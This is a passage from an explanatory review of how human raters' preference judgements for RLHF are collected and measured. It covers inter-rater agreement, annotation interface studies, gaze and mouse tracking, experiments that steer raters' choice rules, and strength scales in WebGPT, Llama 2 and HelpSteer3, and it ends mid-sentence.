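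During the main work, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had disagreed with others. Labellers could discuss difficult pairs in a chat room, come to office hours or talk to a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. They paid labellers by the hour, not per comparison, which removed one reason to take shortcuts.

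Raters' standards can also shift as they gain experience. To check for this, the researchers included comparisons between the same model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and the share of wins stayed roughly constant.

#### What changed in the results

In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did badly. This may be partly because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short human-written summaries, which tended to be poor.

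For news, labellers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked these comparisons themselves and mostly agreed. News stories usually put the main facts first, so labellers can prefer copied text even when they read carefully.

Raters also preferred the larger trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. But its reward model had learned to favour long summaries more than people did. When labellers edited summaries to improve them, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the reward model did so 83% of the time. For edits that made a summary shorter, the figures were 76% and 63%. Conciseness was on the list of qualities, but the reward model was trained on the choices without the list.

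Stiennon and colleagues found the naive interpretations helpful but did not test them separately. They also changed the raters' instructions, training and feedback and the number of summaries on the screen, and they no longer trained the model while labels were still arriving. Any of these could explain the better data. The labelling took thousands of hours, and a team with the resources for only one of the changes has no evidence about which to choose.

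### How often the labellers and researchers agreed

Raw agreement was much higher in 2020, but raters are more likely to pick the same summary by chance when choosing from two than from four. The kappa values in the table correct for this, assuming every position on the screen is equally likely to be chosen.

| Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by chance | 25% | 50% |
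| Between labellers | 46% (kappa 0.28) | 72% (kappa 0.44) |
| Between a labeller and a researcher | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |
| Between researchers | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects. The labellers agreed with the researchers far less often than that in 2019, but at least as often in 2020. This is good evidence that the labellers had come to apply the researchers' standards, though not that those standards were right.

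The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but its appendix gives the same figure as the agreement between labellers. The table follows the appendix, which is more detailed. For 2020, the figure for labellers covers all the training data, while the two below it come from comparisons between summaries by one model. The comparisons between labellers and researchers leave out pairs for which either person was indifferent, so they are weak evidence of how often people agree on the closest pairs.

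Agreement also depended on how difficult the pairs were to compare. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same well-trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%.

That last figure doesn't measure reliability, because people who have discussed a question no longer answer independently, and some may have deferred to a confident colleague. Still, discussion would probably have settled fewer disagreements if most of them came from lasting differences in taste. It is more likely that one person had often missed something the other could point out.

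Combining several people's answers is a cheaper way to reduce errors. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers had made independent mistakes, the figure would have been 81%, so either the researchers were sometimes wrong or labellers tended to make the same mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one answer per pair anyway, because they wanted as many different pairs as possible.

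### A new screen and lower agreement

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Google researchers Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tried to improve how annotators read. Their six trained annotators had been judging summaries for at least six months, and Google paid them by the day, regardless of how much they finished.

The researchers asked the annotators what made the work difficult and designed a new screen based on their answers. The text was easier to read, and clicking on a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. An annotator could click on a name, for example, and see at once which summaries mentioned it. The researchers then collected judgements on 500 documents with each screen, from three annotators per document.

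| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the best of five summaries | Rank the best of five summaries, choosing how many to include |
| Highlighting | None | Available |
| Annotators' experience with the screen | Six months | None |
| Average kappa | 0.59 | 0.46, and 0.52 in the last 100 judgements |

Agreement on the best summary fell. With five equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.59 means that two annotators picked the same summary about 67% of the time, and a kappa of 0.46 means about 57%. (Averages of the individual pairs of annotators come out slightly lower, at 0.57 and 0.44, but the drop is the same.)

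The task changed when highlighting was added, so we can't conclude that highlighting made the judgements worse. Ranking several summaries takes more thought than picking one, and an annotator who can include two good summaries in the ranking may also worry less about which comes first.

Unfamiliarity with the new screen is another possible cause, since the annotators had used the old one for six months and may have developed shared habits that did not carry over. The rise to 0.52 fits this explanation, but the annotators were also getting used to the ranking task, and the last 100 judgements may have involved easier documents. The two screens also seem to have had different batches of documents, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the original drop too.

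To separate these effects, the researchers would need to test each task with and without highlighting, giving annotators equal practice and comparable documents. If agreement were lower for ranking in both conditions, the task would be the cause. Gooding and colleagues call their work a pilot study and plan further experiments that keep the task the same.

The figures for individual annotators do not establish whether the highlighting lowered agreement. Average agreement with the others fell for everyone except the annotator who never used the highlighting, but that annotator had the lowest agreement on the old screen and so had less room to fall. The average for the annotator who used the highlighting most fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a smaller drop than for the four others whose agreement fell.

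#### Praise for a tool that people rarely used

All six annotators wrote that the highlighting was useful, although one never used it. Together they selected 1,836 words in about 1,500 judgements, little more than one per judgement, and the heaviest user selected 509 of them.

Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators felt they had to praise a tool their employer had built. This seems plausible, particularly because the researchers had designed the tool in response to the annotators' complaints. Some annotators may also have sincerely liked the idea but not yet got used to clicking on words. Either way, a questionnaire alone would have made the new screen look like a success.

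Even the annotators who used the tool highlighted different words. In the 71 documents where the two most active annotators both highlighted words, the lighter user selected only 22% of the words that the heavier user did. Most of the words they both chose were nouns, so both were probably checking whether a summary mentioned the right people and things.

The screen also recorded how often annotators changed their minds about the best summary, which was related to how well they agreed. Gooding and colleagues interpret frequent changes as a sign of uncertainty. A project could record these changes without extra work for the rater and use them to find the pairs that need a second opinion.

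### Recording where people look

Eye trackers give a more direct record of reading. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people who compared AI responses to written prompts. For each prompt, participants read and rated one response, then another, and then chose the better one. They could also skip a prompt if they did not know enough about the subject, which is like a "cannot judge" option offered before the responses.

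People read preferred responses differently from rejected ones. They saw the responses one after the other, so they had nothing to compare the first with as they read it. Any difference in how they read it must come from the response itself or from their first impression of it. Raters who see two texts side by side can go back and forth, so their eye movements may be quite different.

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports a similar test with images. Thirty people each compared 60 side-by-side pairs of AI-generated images. For each pair, they had to choose left or right and then rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers gave them no criteria and no time limit. Eye movements predicted both the choice and the confidence. This does not show that looking at an image makes people choose it, because they may look longer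 at an image they already prefer.

Laboratory eye trackers are too expensive and awkward for most annotation projects, and webcams are usually too imprecise to follow reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) therefore uses mouse movements to record how annotators read during preference judgements. Wilcox and colleagues had already found that mouse tracking can show when readers skip words or return to earlier ones, and that it detects standard reading effects about as well as an eye tracker.

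*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) combines mouse and eye tracking with a chat task. For some topics, participants saw two responses side by side, while for others they saw one at a time and compared it with the previous one. The researchers also randomly told the AI models to answer in bullet points, to test whether the format changes where people look. They used large type to make the eye tracking more accurate, and long responses scrolled inside their boxes, so participants could see less of a response at once and may have read differently from someone with smaller type and a bigger window.

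This kind of record can show that a rater never reached the end of a response. It is less informative about the parts the rater did read, because a long look at a sentence can come from interest, doubt or difficult wording.

### Responses split into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious reading aid than highlighted words. Its software uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims with one piece of information each. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor's film work into four claims, including that he has directed two short films.

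Another program estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword for what they have in common. A rater can quickly see which points both responses make and which only one makes. The rater can still read the full responses, and can collapse the claims.

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each chose the more helpful response in ten pairs, five shown on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF. The researchers measured accuracy by checking these choices against human labels in a dataset from Anthropic.

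| | Ordinary screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the existing label | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | – | 18 seconds longer |

The difference of 4.7 percentage points amounts to one more matching answer in about 21 comparisons. It is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the experiment used only ten conversations. The researchers chose conversations whose responses were fairly long, similar in length and free of specialist subjects. Ten other conversations might have given a noticeably different result.

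The "accuracy" score measures only agreement with an earlier label, and someone who chose the other response may have had a good reason. DxHF could raise the score by helping people read more carefully, or by directing everybody to the same few claims. The second possibility is a concern because a language model writes the claims and another program decides which to fade. Shi and colleagues recognise this risk and tried to limit it by keeping the original wording and order as far as they could.

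The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who gave the highest confidence rating. They conclude that DxHF helps most when raters are unsure, and a simulation with a language model in place of the raters gave a similar result. However, people rated their confidence after using each screen, so the screens may have affected who counted as unsure.

Whether the gain is worth 18 seconds depends on the alternative. It is about as large as the five points that Stiennon and colleagues gained by combining three labellers' answers, and paying two more people to read everything would usually cost more. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts and different measures of accuracy.

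A smaller experiment tested which features helped. Thirty-six people each made three comparisons with the full version, three with a version without the connecting lines and three with a version without the grey shading. They rated the full version the most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 and 3.81. Their answers also matched the existing labels most often when they used the full version, but the percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 matches out of 108 answers per version. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which version made people more accurate.

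One participant warned that a reader who focuses on the claims may never get an overall impression of the text. Shi and colleagues agree that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. By contrast, OpenAI's screen for naive interpretations made people read each summary as a whole. A list of claims works better when the main question is which response contains the right information.

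### Definitions that raters did not find

Raters can only follow reading instructions they notice. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched the 20 participants in the Fraunhofer study described earlier. Five of them compared texts in pairs, and the others used three different methods. The screens had definitions for abstract criteria such as honesty, but most participants had trouble finding them.

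The definitions appeared after a delay when a participant held the mouse pointer over a small "i" icon, so many people moved on before seeing them. Clicking the icon sent participants to the top of the page. Some found the definitions only after a researcher in the room told them where to look, and someone working alone at home would not have had that help. Two raters who hadn't seen the definitions could disagree about whether a text was honest because each had made up their own definition.

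The layout also made it hard to check the text. People who compared pairs or scored single texts had to keep scrolling between the text and the questions, and 70% of them mentioned this in interviews. Raters who tire of scrolling back may start to answer from memory. Participants filled in only 18% of the comment boxes.

The researchers then redesigned the screen for scoring single texts. They added an introductory page, put the definitions behind underlined links and kept the source and the AI-generated text visible while the participant scrolled. They also put all the questions into one table with the same five answer options, and asked participants to comment specifically on how they had reached a decision. Five new people tested the redesigned screen.

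| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average words of comment per person | 52 | 177 |
| Uses of the middle score, by all five people together | 59 | 33 |
| Consistency between raters (intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Participants no longer complained about reading or finding the texts, although two of the five still had difficulty finding the definitions. The researchers report that participants took 16 minutes longer on average, but the times listed for the individual pages add up to a difference of nearly 14 minutes. Most of the extra time went into writing comments.

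Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new screen made people think more slowly and therefore more accurately. With five people per screen, a change from 0.965 to 0.975 is very weak evidence for this, and consistency was already high because the texts ranged from the best GPT-4 had written to the worst from a much weaker model. People may have used the middle score less often because the new screen had different labels for the scores. The clearest improvement was in the comments, which became more than three times as long after the researchers asked a more specific question.

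The researchers did not test the redesign on pairs, which would require the screen to show two responses and the source at once.

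## Experiments that change what raters are told or believe

Researchers have run a few controlled experiments with short clips of simulated vehicles. Unlike OpenAI's second summary project, which changed several things at once, each experiment changed one thing and drew the pairs from the same pool. Asking a different question, training people or showing them a video beforehand could each change which clip they chose. If answers change that easily, it is harder to say what the choices in a preference dataset represent.

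### Two ways to judge a clip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called the partial return. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could move people towards either rule.

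Participants first learned a game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination worth 50 points. A move on ordinary road loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 point, and hitting a sheep loses 50 points and ends the game. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long.

Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination. On path A it drives three moves straight towards it, which costs 3 points. On path B it wanders off and finishes on a coin seven moves away, which costs only 2. Path B has the higher partial return, by 1 point. But the van now has four more moves to make than it would after path A, so the best final score it can still reach is 3 points lower. When nothing in the game is random, the regret of a path is

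$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $R$ is the partial return and $V^*$ is the best score obtainable from a position. Path A has a regret of 0 and path B a regret of 3. Putting each difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who judges by partial return picks B 73% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks A 95% of the time.

If the rater picks A because it ends near the destination, software that treats the choice as based on partial return will wrongly infer that A's three moves earned more points than B's.

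### Numbers, training and a new question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. The first showed raters each path's partial return or regret. This was a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires knowing the rewards that the software is supposed to learn.

The second experiment taught people one of the rules. They learned to calculate its score and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They then had to pick the path with the highest "score so far" (partial return) or "biggest possible final score" (regret), depending on the rule they had learned.

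The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered towards that rule.

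| Intervention | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The numbers on the screen had a large effect, although nobody told participants to use them. Training also had a large effect, at least for partial return, but some of it may come from a difference in the questions. Trained participants answered "Which path has the highest score so far?", which requires a calculation, while the control group said what they preferred.

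People trained to apply a rule also pressed the "can't tell" button less often. The control group pressed it for 27 of 500 pairs, the group trained in regret for 9 and the group trained in partial return for 3. The rule gave people a way to answer pairs they might otherwise have skipped. The researchers discarded all "can't tell" answers.

In the third row, people trained on the van game, then judged the paths of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. The training in partial return carried over to the new game, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret takes more work to calculate. People trained in regret found it harder to focus and rated their skill at the calculation at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, because 73% of the control group's answers already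 matched regret.

In every row, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return, even though reward learning most commonly assumes that preferences follow partial return. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happened in an Atari clip may have led contractors to judge it differently than they naturally would have.

Changing the question moved answers about ten percentage points towards partial return and had no clear effect on regret. A follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a sensible decision can end badly. One group saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers wrote to draw attention to where the van ended up. It instead moved answers significantly towards regret, the rule about good decisions, so designers evidently cannot rely on raters to read a question as intended.

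These experiments are small, with nine or ten people per group in all but the first, so one unusual person can shift a result. The significance tests also treat hundreds of answers as independent, although each person gave about 50 of them. The researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or answering carelessly, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. The training may have helped people understand the game, but the groups may no longer be comparable after such uneven exclusions.

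Most of the interventions produced better reward models, as intended. When the raters' answers fitted the assumed rule more closely, the software more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. The exception was training raters in partial return on the original game, where the answers fitted the rule much better but the learned rewards were worse. The researchers attribute this to a general difficulty in working out rewards from partial returns.

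### A video of a bad driver

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, which the agent may never achieve. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a dangerous one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters judge a clip by what they believe this particular agent can do. The regret formula would then use the score the rater expects the agent to get instead of the best possible score, $V^*$.

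The first test of the idea used simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, while raters who assumed perfect control produced −8.5. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control did better, producing 3.1 compared with 1.5 for raters with accurate beliefs.

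The human study used a driving simulator. One group watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third watched no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, shown side by side, on a graded scale. The driving was legal in every clip, but in each pair one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

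People who had seen the crash video favoured the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good-driving video (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). With an effect of this size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, so the study does not show which video caused the difference.

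Because one person's answers are related, Dandekar and colleagues averaged each person's answers and compared the three groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses only the ranks of the averages (p = 0.033). They then compared each pair of groups with Dunn's test, corrected for the number of comparisons. They rejected a mixed-effects ordinal model, which would have used every answer separately, because it assumes that a video shifts answers equally at every point on the scale and because they had only 46 people per group.

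The researchers' filtering is a bigger concern than their choice of test. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped 8 of those to make the groups equal in size. To remove careless answers, they also kept only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. But a video of a crash could affect how confident people feel about a fast clip, and then the filter would keep different kinds of answers in each group.

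The crash may also have made people think about the dangers of driving in general, not about this car. As a check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the replies for how safe they made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video, so people had at least noticed that the car drove badly. Adding a group that watched a different driver crash would have made the check stronger.

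Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the agent currently behaves before they judge it. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer who hid the agent's failures would be manipulating the raters.

### What the 20% figure for PRISM counts

Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data contains many non-attitudes, and also many "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

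Their main evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. They count a pair of items with very similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person scored them at least 15 points apart. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. These are pointwise ratings, so the figure does not measure how often people change their minds in a side-by-side comparison.

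The figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves about the same response either, as a breakdown of the 136 pairs shows.

| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | Number |
|---|---|
| Very similar prompts | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical prompts and responses | 65 |
| Identical prompts and responses, from the same model | 44 |

In more than half of the pairs, the person had scored two different responses. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a poor one 50 is doing what the task requires.

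The 44 exact repeats are better evidence that scores are unstable. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, and do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 44 could be most of the repeats or a small minority, so we cannot use them to estimate how often raters are self-consistent.

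A robustness check in the same paper casts further doubt on the 20% figure. It used the same threshold for similar prompts but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, and 55% were inconsistent. The rate was almost the same for loosely similar prompts (54%) as for identical ones (55%). If unstable opinions about the same content were the main cause, identical prompts should have produced fewer inconsistencies. More likely, many of these pairs also contained different responses.

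Context may also affect how people score exact repeats. One person scored the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" at 100 once and at 50 another time. They may have been scoring the conversation before the reply, in which case the difference isn't necessarily irrational.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They inferred these categories by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, which they acknowledge is a matter of interpretation.

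Their second dataset, PluriHarms, has a fairer test of wording. Its annotators scored how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. On these pairs, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a near-identical request in other technical terms. Three pairs are too few for a reliable estimate of how often this happens with prompts in general, but they show that wording can matter a great deal to some people.

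In the same dataset, annotators who scored prompts on the same theme more consistently also rated them 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters for consistency may therefore change a project's results as well as reduce noise, but this does not establish that the consistent annotators were right.

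### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, measured raters' self-consistency by showing ten participants the same pairs of responses again after three days. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not say that a more personal answer was better.

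Participants preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), which leaves 34 of 46 (74%) for the rest. The study used only the "much better" answers to test its models because the "slightly better" ones were considered too inconsistent.

Some of the changed answers may have been moves to "about the same", which is a smaller change than switching sides. The sample is also tiny, so 17 of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Someone who answered at random the second time would pick the same side 40% of the time if they used all five answers equally, or 50% if they never chose the middle one. The weak preferences may therefore have been only a little more consistent than random answers.

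People may still have had a preference even though their answers matched only 59% of the time. In the earlier example based on Thurstone's account, raters who preferred A 70% of the time gave matching answers nearly 59% of the time. They would have to prefer A 80% of the time to reach the overall rate of 68%. A reward model can learn from preferences like these if it has enough of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes 75% of the time can be a real but weak preference. They object that repeated answers can also vary because of the wording or the order on the screen, and that a reward model should not learn from that variation. A researcher cannot tell these causes apart from two answers to an unchanged pair, and would have to repeat some pairs exactly, some with new wording and some with the sides swapped.

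Human verdicts in *PARIKSHA* were far more stable, even when the two responses were swapped. The tasks and raters were different, so a project can't estimate its own raters' self-consistency from another project's data.

### The rater's preference or the designer's standard

Raters who follow the same detailed rule should agree more often. Stiennon and colleagues used detailed instructions, training and feedback to get their labellers to match the researchers' choices. People disagree about whether answers produced this way are still the raters' own preferences.

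Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the practice. Software that learns from comparisons must be built on an assumed rule for how people choose, and if raters use a different rule, it will learn the wrong rewards even from sincere answers. The researchers say their interventions change only how people turn their values into a choice, not the values themselves.

They also point out that asking only "Which do you prefer?" is not neutral. They cite research by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater given no instructions may therefore still be following a rule that the researcher doesn't know about.

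But it is easy to claim that people's values stay the same in a game where the researchers supplied those values and every participant had learned what a coin was worth and what a sheep cost. Nobody can give raters a similar list of values for chatbot replies. Researchers who instruct raters to put accuracy before warmth are telling them what to value, and some raters would have chosen differently without that instruction.

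A survey by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows that people can apply a rule without believing in it. After the first training experiment, they asked participants how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their rule picked, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 in the group taught regret and 4.2 in the group taught partial return. Yet about 75% of the comparison answers matched the taught rule in both groups, so those answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

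Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency checks cannot detect a misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean "supportive", but the two will often disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question when raters interpret it differently. If the disagreement comes from different values, they suggest methods that represent both views. A strict definition would raise agreement in either case, but it would hide a real difference between people if their values differ.

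Whether to give raters a standard to apply depends on what the data is for. If a van has to reach its destination or a summary has to be accurate, the designer has good reason to set one, and raters' personal tastes matter little. If a company wants to know which replies its users like, telling raters how to weigh the replies' qualities partly determines the answer in advance. A project could measure the effect of its instructions by also giving some of the pairs to people who haven't read the instructions.

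Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could also ask raters more than one question. For example, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing if asked about outcomes, but they might say that buying the ticket was a mistake if asked about decisions. Both answers are useful, and a dataset built on one question would contain only one of them.

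## Chat assistants, strength scales and what training does with ties

A dataset for training a chat assistant can contain recipes, computer code and requests for dangerous information, so no single short rule can decide which reply is better in every case. Most of the projects below therefore let raters say how strongly they prefer a reply. The projects differ in whether raters can call two replies equal and in how the software later treats close comparisons.

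In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons for its chat models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a public NVIDIA dataset covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English.

| | WebGPT | Llama 2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
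|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 21,500 | Over 1.4 million | About 40,500 |
| Answers on the scale | 5 | 8 | 6, plus "Neither response is valid" |
| Neutral answer | "Equally good" | None | None |
| Agreement between raters | 73% | Higher for clearer differences | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |
| Close contests in reward-model training | Half a vote for each side | A win with a small margin | Left out if the average rounds to zero |

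Two other influential projects, both from 2022, used different interfaces. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked several outputs for each prompt, and Anthropic's raters used a graded slider between two replies. Ranking four outputs without ties gives six pairwise preferences.

### The middle of the scale

WebGPT's contractors chose from "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". Of the three scales in the table, only this one let raters declare a tie.

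Meta's annotators had to pick a winner and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last answer covers both near-ties and pairs that the annotator could not judge, and the data contains a winner for both.

HelpSteer3-Preference has no neutral answer, but some of its pairs still end up as ties. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. Wang and colleagues then processed the answers in four steps:

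1. They removed the pair if even one annotator had answered "Neither response is valid".
2. They kept the three scores that agreed most with each other.
3. They removed the pair if those three scores differed by more than 2 points.
4. They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

A final score of 0 counts as a tie. If step 3 refers to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, three scores with both signs can remain only if all of them are −1 or 1, because −1 and 2 are already 3 points apart. Every tie would then be a pair on which three people each called one reply "slightly better" but split two to one over which it was. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but did not use them to train reward models.

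The same steps can produce a definite label even when annotators seriously disagree. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 1 and 2, so the pair goes into the dataset as "Response 2 is slightly better", although two annotators clearly preferred Response 1.

This filtering also raises the reported agreement. The researchers calculated the weighted kappa of 0.89 after removing the answers that disagreed most, and they name the filtering as one reason it is high. It does not measure how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

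WebGPT's 73% agreement rate is easier to interpret. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person answered "Equally good" and the other picked a winner. Under this rule, two people who answered at random and chose "Equally good" a fifth of the time would have an agreement rate of about 52%. The 73% is therefore roughly comparable with the 72% for OpenAI's summary labellers, where chance agreement was 50%.

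### When both replies are bad

HelpSteer3-Preference excludes a pair if even one annotator selects "Neither response is valid", even if four others could choose a better reply. This keeps invalid pairs out of the data, but it also removes pairs where one poor reply was less harmful or less wrong than the other.

In the safety part of Meta's task, annotators chose the better reply and also recorded which replies were safe. Both replies were unsafe in 35% of the safety data, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred reply was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta kept the pairs with two unsafe replies, and developers can use the safety labels to identify preferred replies that were unsafe, which they couldn't do from the preferences alone.

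Meta's researchers believed that people would prefer safer replies, so they left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, which means the remaining data cannot be used to test that belief.

### Instructions on truth, help and harm

WebGPT's instructions were the most demanding. For each comparison, contractors had a seven-step procedure:

1. Check whether the question made sense.
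2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references were.
4. Mark how well the references supported each claim, and how relevant the claim was.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on support, coherence and other qualities.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

For the final choice, unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and finally irrelevant material. Contractors could depart from this order when they thought it sensible.

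Contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim. They did not have to research whether it was true, which would have been difficult and subjective. This standard is easier to apply consistently, but a response that quotes a mistaken source could still be rated well.

An average comparison took about ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for the robot clips, so the whole set would have taken around 3,600 hours. But for most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could skip everything except the final rating in the rest. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps may still have made people read more carefully, but the researchers did not test this separately.

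Nakano and colleagues used much shorter instructions to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers on Reddit. They worried that their own criteria might not match those of ordinary users, so they hired new contractors who had never seen the long instructions. These contractors judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, looked up doubtful claims with a search engine, and preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Other contractors, who followed the long instructions, compared WebGPT's answers with ones written by people using the same browser, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. The gap between 69% and 56% does not measure the effect of the instructions, because WebGPT's answers were compared with different alternatives. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, partly because short instructions make it harder to know why people chose an answer.

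Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Clear instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under one set and unsafe under the other. The researchers trained a reward model for each goal, citing earlier Anthropic work that found the two sometimes conflict. When annotators rated one reply significantly more helpful, the helpfulness model's scores matched their choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model's 64.6%. The guidelines raters follow therefore noticeably affect how a reward model scores replies.

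HelpSteer3-Preference may show a similar effect for code. Its annotators considered whether code worked, had enough comments and followed a recognised style. A reward model trained only on these code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a test in which only correctness counts. A model trained only on the science comparisons scored 66.7% on the same questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style instructions explain the poor result. That is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 questions, in which case the two scores would differ by five answers.

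### How a strength label enters the loss

Strength scales record some of the information that Whitfill and Slocum found missing from simple votes, but this only matters if the software uses the labels. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues discarded the difference in strength by merging "much better" with "better" before training, and they counted "Equally good" as half a vote for each side.

Meta's researchers added a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

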